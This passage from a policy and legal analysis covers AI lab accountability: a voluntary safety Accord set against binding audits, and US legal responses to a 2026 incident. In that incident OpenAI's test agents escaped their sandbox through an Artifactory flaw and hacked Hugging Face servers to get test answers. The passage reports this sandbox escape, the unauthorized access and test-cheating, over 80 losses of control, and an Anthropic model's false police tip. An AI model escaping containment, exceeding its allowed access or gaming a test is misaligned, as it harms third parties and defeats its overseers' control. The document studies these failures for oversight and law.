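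The last row deals with private delegation. The auditor only reports, and a federal official decides whether to bar the model. If the auditor missed its deadline, the department would decide without the report, so a private company could not keep a model off the market merely by delaying its report.

Under this version, Lab A would have to give its auditor the model that writes working attack code. The auditor's testers would try to get past the safeguards and presumably succeed, as earlier testers did. The department would receive their report at the same time as Lab A's board and could bar the release until the safeguards passed a new test. Under the Accord, Lab A could receive the same findings and release the model anyway.

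The wait would be up to 40 days for each major release. A lab whose model was safe would lose sales for no benefit, and customers would get a useful product later. Congress could shorten the wait for models that differ little from ones that have already passed, but someone would have to decide how small the difference must be.

### The foreign-investment test

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks. It sometimes lets a deal go ahead if the companies sign an agreement to reduce the risk. The law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire by a former member of the committee's staff, applies this standard to the Accord. It notes that government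 lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from any such agreement, because nobody could prove that a company had broken a commitment worded that way.

The Accord is weakest on enforcement. No official can fine a lab for ignoring it, whereas the committee's agreements carry penalties, and in 2024 the committee disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking one. The December timetable makes the Accord a little easier to verify because outsiders can check whether each company has announced an auditor, but they have no right to see the auditor's findings. On effectiveness, the former official argues that the Accord doesn't change the labs' commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead. An auditor may still find problems that a willing lab will fix.

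The department could verify compliance with the binding version because the auditor would send it the full report directly. The department could also enforce it, if it had enough staff to read the reports and act within ten days. The binding version is less certain to be effective, because a lab could pass a poor official test and still release a dangerous model, with a certificate that makes customers less careful.

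The committee also has leverage over companies, which accept its terms because the president can otherwise block a deal they want to complete. The White House had nothing comparable to withhold when the six executives signed the Accord.

Federal buyers could put most of the terms in the table into their contracts now, without a new law from Congress, and decline to buy any model that failed to meet them. Lab A could still sell a failing model to everyone else.

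## Who investigates and punishes when a lab fails

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how American law deals with a lab that loses control of its models. Several authorities are investigating OpenAI, and California has sued it. By early December none of them had announced a fine or a settlement over the attack.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could hack. The company turned off some safeguards to see everything the models could do, and ran them in a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them off the internet.

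According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test. From 11 to 13 July they used login details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over some of its servers. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

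OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the escape. By 26 May agents in training had reached the internet through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden access around then. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a hacking test whose agents were passing messages through Artifactory, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the escape.

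Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days later and asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI then asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only (Fortune, 2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore did not cover the warnings from May and June, which the public knows about mainly from OpenAI's own account.

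### Who found out, and how

No authority appears to have learned of the attack on Hugging Face through a report required by a frontier AI law. OpenAI noticed the attack well after the threat was over and the FBI had received an alert, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). California's SB 53 probably did not require a report.

| Authority | How it learned of the attack | What it has done |
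|---|---|---|
| FBI | An alert that came before OpenAI noticed the attack | Announced no charges |
| State attorneys general | Probably from the public announcements | Fifteen told OpenAI in August to preserve its records; Alabama opened an investigation |
| Senate subcommittee | Probably from the public announcements | Sent letters to OpenAI's head on 9 September |
| FTC | Not disclosed | Opened an investigation over the summer; demanded documents on 14 October |
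| California Attorney General | Not disclosed; his office says it has been involved from the start | Served subpoenas in the autumn; sued on 16 November |
| European Commission | Not disclosed; the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but may not cover an internal test | Asked OpenAI how many incidents it had and what it changed |

### Where the federal system stops

Punishing a lab takes four steps:

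1. Officials learn of the failure.
2. They obtain the evidence, by subpoena if necessary.
3. They identify a legal duty that the lab breached.
4. A court or agency imposes a remedy, such as a fine or an order to change.

Federal officials got past the first step because the companies disclosed what happened. They can complete the second because the FTC and Congress can demand documents. They can't get past the third because no federal statute required OpenAI to keep its agents in a sandbox, to end a test after an alarm or to tell anyone when agents escaped. CAISI and two security agencies have since advised labs to do much of this, but labs don't have to follow the advice.

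Federal lawyers therefore have to show that OpenAI breached some other duty, such as the duty not to deceive its customers.

### The FTC and broken promises

The FTC confirmed on 30 September, a day after the White House Accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later it sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Engadget also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

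Under the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has not announced which claims it is examining, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows what a case might look like. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

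Proving that such a claim was false may be easier than proving that it mattered to customers. A bank that connects OpenAI's agents to its own network probably cares how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but someone who pays for ChatGPT to write emails may not.

Like SB 53, deception law gives labs a reason to promise less, because a lab that never described how it contains its models could not have misled anyone about its containment. But state law requires large labs to publish safety frameworks, which give the FTC some written claims to check.

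An unfairness case would not depend on a promise. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI's testing caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh that injury. Hugging Face's users had no way to avoid the attack, but the known injury to them was fairly small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP.

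The lack of a technical standard would also cause problems at the fourth step. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order requiring OpenAI to use "adequate" sandboxes could fail for the same reason.

The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation if the company later breaks an order. Facebook settled an FTC case about its privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 over claims that it had broken the settlement. A first FTC case against OpenAI might matter mostly because OpenAI could then be fined for breaking the resulting order.

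Whether the FTC brings a case at all may depend on the White House, since Trump can now dismiss the commissioners.

### Hacking without a hacker

The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offences apply only when someone accesses a computer intentionally and without authorisation.

The agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's servers. They do not seem to have meant any harm, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a lack of malice would not excuse a human hacker who stole the answers to a test, because the crime is deliberately gaining access without permission.

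But prosecutors can't charge a model. A company normally commits a crime through its employees, so prosecutors would need to find an employee who intended the access. OpenAI's staff meant to test hacking inside a sandbox. Prosecutors could point to the alarms and argue that staff knew agents were getting out and carried on. This would be good evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of recklessness. One part of the Act punishes reckless damage, but only when the access was intentional.

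Victims can sue under the same Act if they lost at least $5,000, but they must also prove intent. Two bills meant to close this gap would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat), and Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act.

### Negligence and defective products

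To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must show that the lab owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused it harm, but need not prove intent. The warnings of May and June would greatly help a plaintiff, and OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI could answer that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

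The harm requirement is harder to meet, because courts often refuse to award damages for negligence that cost the plaintiff only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of their neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face has a better claim, since the agents entered its own systems, but a company that only lost a day's work while Hugging Face cleaned up might recover nothing.

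The victim may not want to sue either. OpenAI's first announcement described the two companies as partners in dealing with the attack (OpenAI, 2026). A public-interest law group did sue OpenAI in a California court in late September, claiming that the company had "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Such a group generally has to show that the conduct harmed it, which is difficult when the hacked servers belonged to someone else.

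Product-liability law can make a company pay for a dangerous defect even if the company was careful. Florida used this theory, among others, in the ten-count complaint it filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). The theory fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because OpenAI had never sold the research model that did most of the damage. If Lab A sold its hacking-capable model and a customer's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have a stronger case, though courts still disagree about whether software counts as a product.

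### California's lawsuit

The states acted faster than the federal government. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A coalition of states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that it could run such tests safely. A state would need a court order to enforce that demand.

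California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, asked for one on 16 November. His first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Like the FTC, he argues partly that statements about safety were misleading.

Bonta's second claim treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, something that harms or endangers many people. He argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim avoids several of the difficulties above because he does not have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise or meant to hack anyone. A judge who agreed with him could order the company to remove the danger. The suit seeks proper monitoring and secure test environments, Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI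 after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

Nuisance law is a risky basis for regulating an industry, though. Judges would have to decide how strong a sandbox should be, without a statute to guide them. Courts in other states have resisted similar uses of nuisance law. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance case over opioid marketing.

The title page of California's complaint cites the competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the competition law. He might also rely on duties in a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with his office when it restructured in 2025. That agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

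The case has already brought out new facts. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to SGGP, which cites NBC News. Not all of the incidents were cyberattacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has cooperated and that he is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

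OpenAI has a point about fairness, because Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems. But prosecutors don't have to sue every company at once, and OpenAI's attack was much larger.

### Congress and its subpoenas

Hawley opened the main congressional inquiry in September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee sent Altman letters, according to *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026). These letters are requests, so the company can choose how much to answer.

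A committee can then subpoena documents or testimony. If a witness refuses, the Senate can ask a court to order compliance or ask the Justice Department to prosecute for contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. Congress can also embarrass executives, put evidence on the public record and use what it learns to write a law, but it can't fine a lab for losing control of its agents.

From January, Democrats will decide whether the subcommittee's inquiry continues, and they seem to want it to. Senator Markey joked on election night that Congress would have to "plant new forests" for all its subpoenas, and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on the party's oversight agenda, according to Lau and colleagues.

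### How large the fines are

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Imposed on a frontier lab so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None announced |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None; starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney General | Civil penalties | None; starts on 1 January 2027 |
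| EU AI Act | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None announced; powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | None over the attack |

In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, or about $8 million an hour. At that rate, OpenAI would take in the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 in about seven and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine, calculated from the same figure, would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The actual EU limit would be lower for now, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover and OpenAI has grown quickly.

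Although the $2,500 penalty looks the smallest, it could produce the largest total, depending on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements one by one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its pelvic mesh marketing, counting the misleading materials separately. If a judge found that Californians had read a false safety claim a million times and counted each reading as a violation, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion.

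### Whether existing law is enough

The response to the Hugging Face attack gives some support to the view of Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force, that existing laws can deal with harm from AI. Officials from both parties found laws they could use within weeks, although no legislator had foreseen agents that would hack a company to cheat on a test. General laws also cover small developers that fall below the thresholds in frontier statutes. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards long before any judge had ruled, presumably in part because it expected lawsuits.

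These laws are much weaker at deterring a catastrophe. Damages depend on the harm a lab has done, not on how much worse the accident could have been. The attack on Hugging Face revealed a serious danger but may have cost its victims little, so a negligence award would give labs only a small reason to prevent a far worse accident.

A lab might be unable to pay for the damage from a real disaster. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, an accident that killed 100,000 people would do $1.3 trillion of damage, which almost no company could pay. A lab that can't pay for the worst outcomes has too little financial reason to avoid them.

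Courts are also slow. California's best-known nuisance case, against makers of lead paint, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Before a trial, a judge can order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but only if someone knows about the danger and persuades the judge. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and by then OpenAI had released a more capable model.

If small failures come before large ones, lawsuits over the small ones could push labs to fix their safeguards in time. OpenAI's 80 losses of control suggest that there will be warnings, but outsiders had heard of only about a third of these incidents. A legal duty to report them would therefore make the existing laws work better. But to stop a model that was already causing a disaster, an official would need something like the emergency order proposed in the FRONTIER Act.
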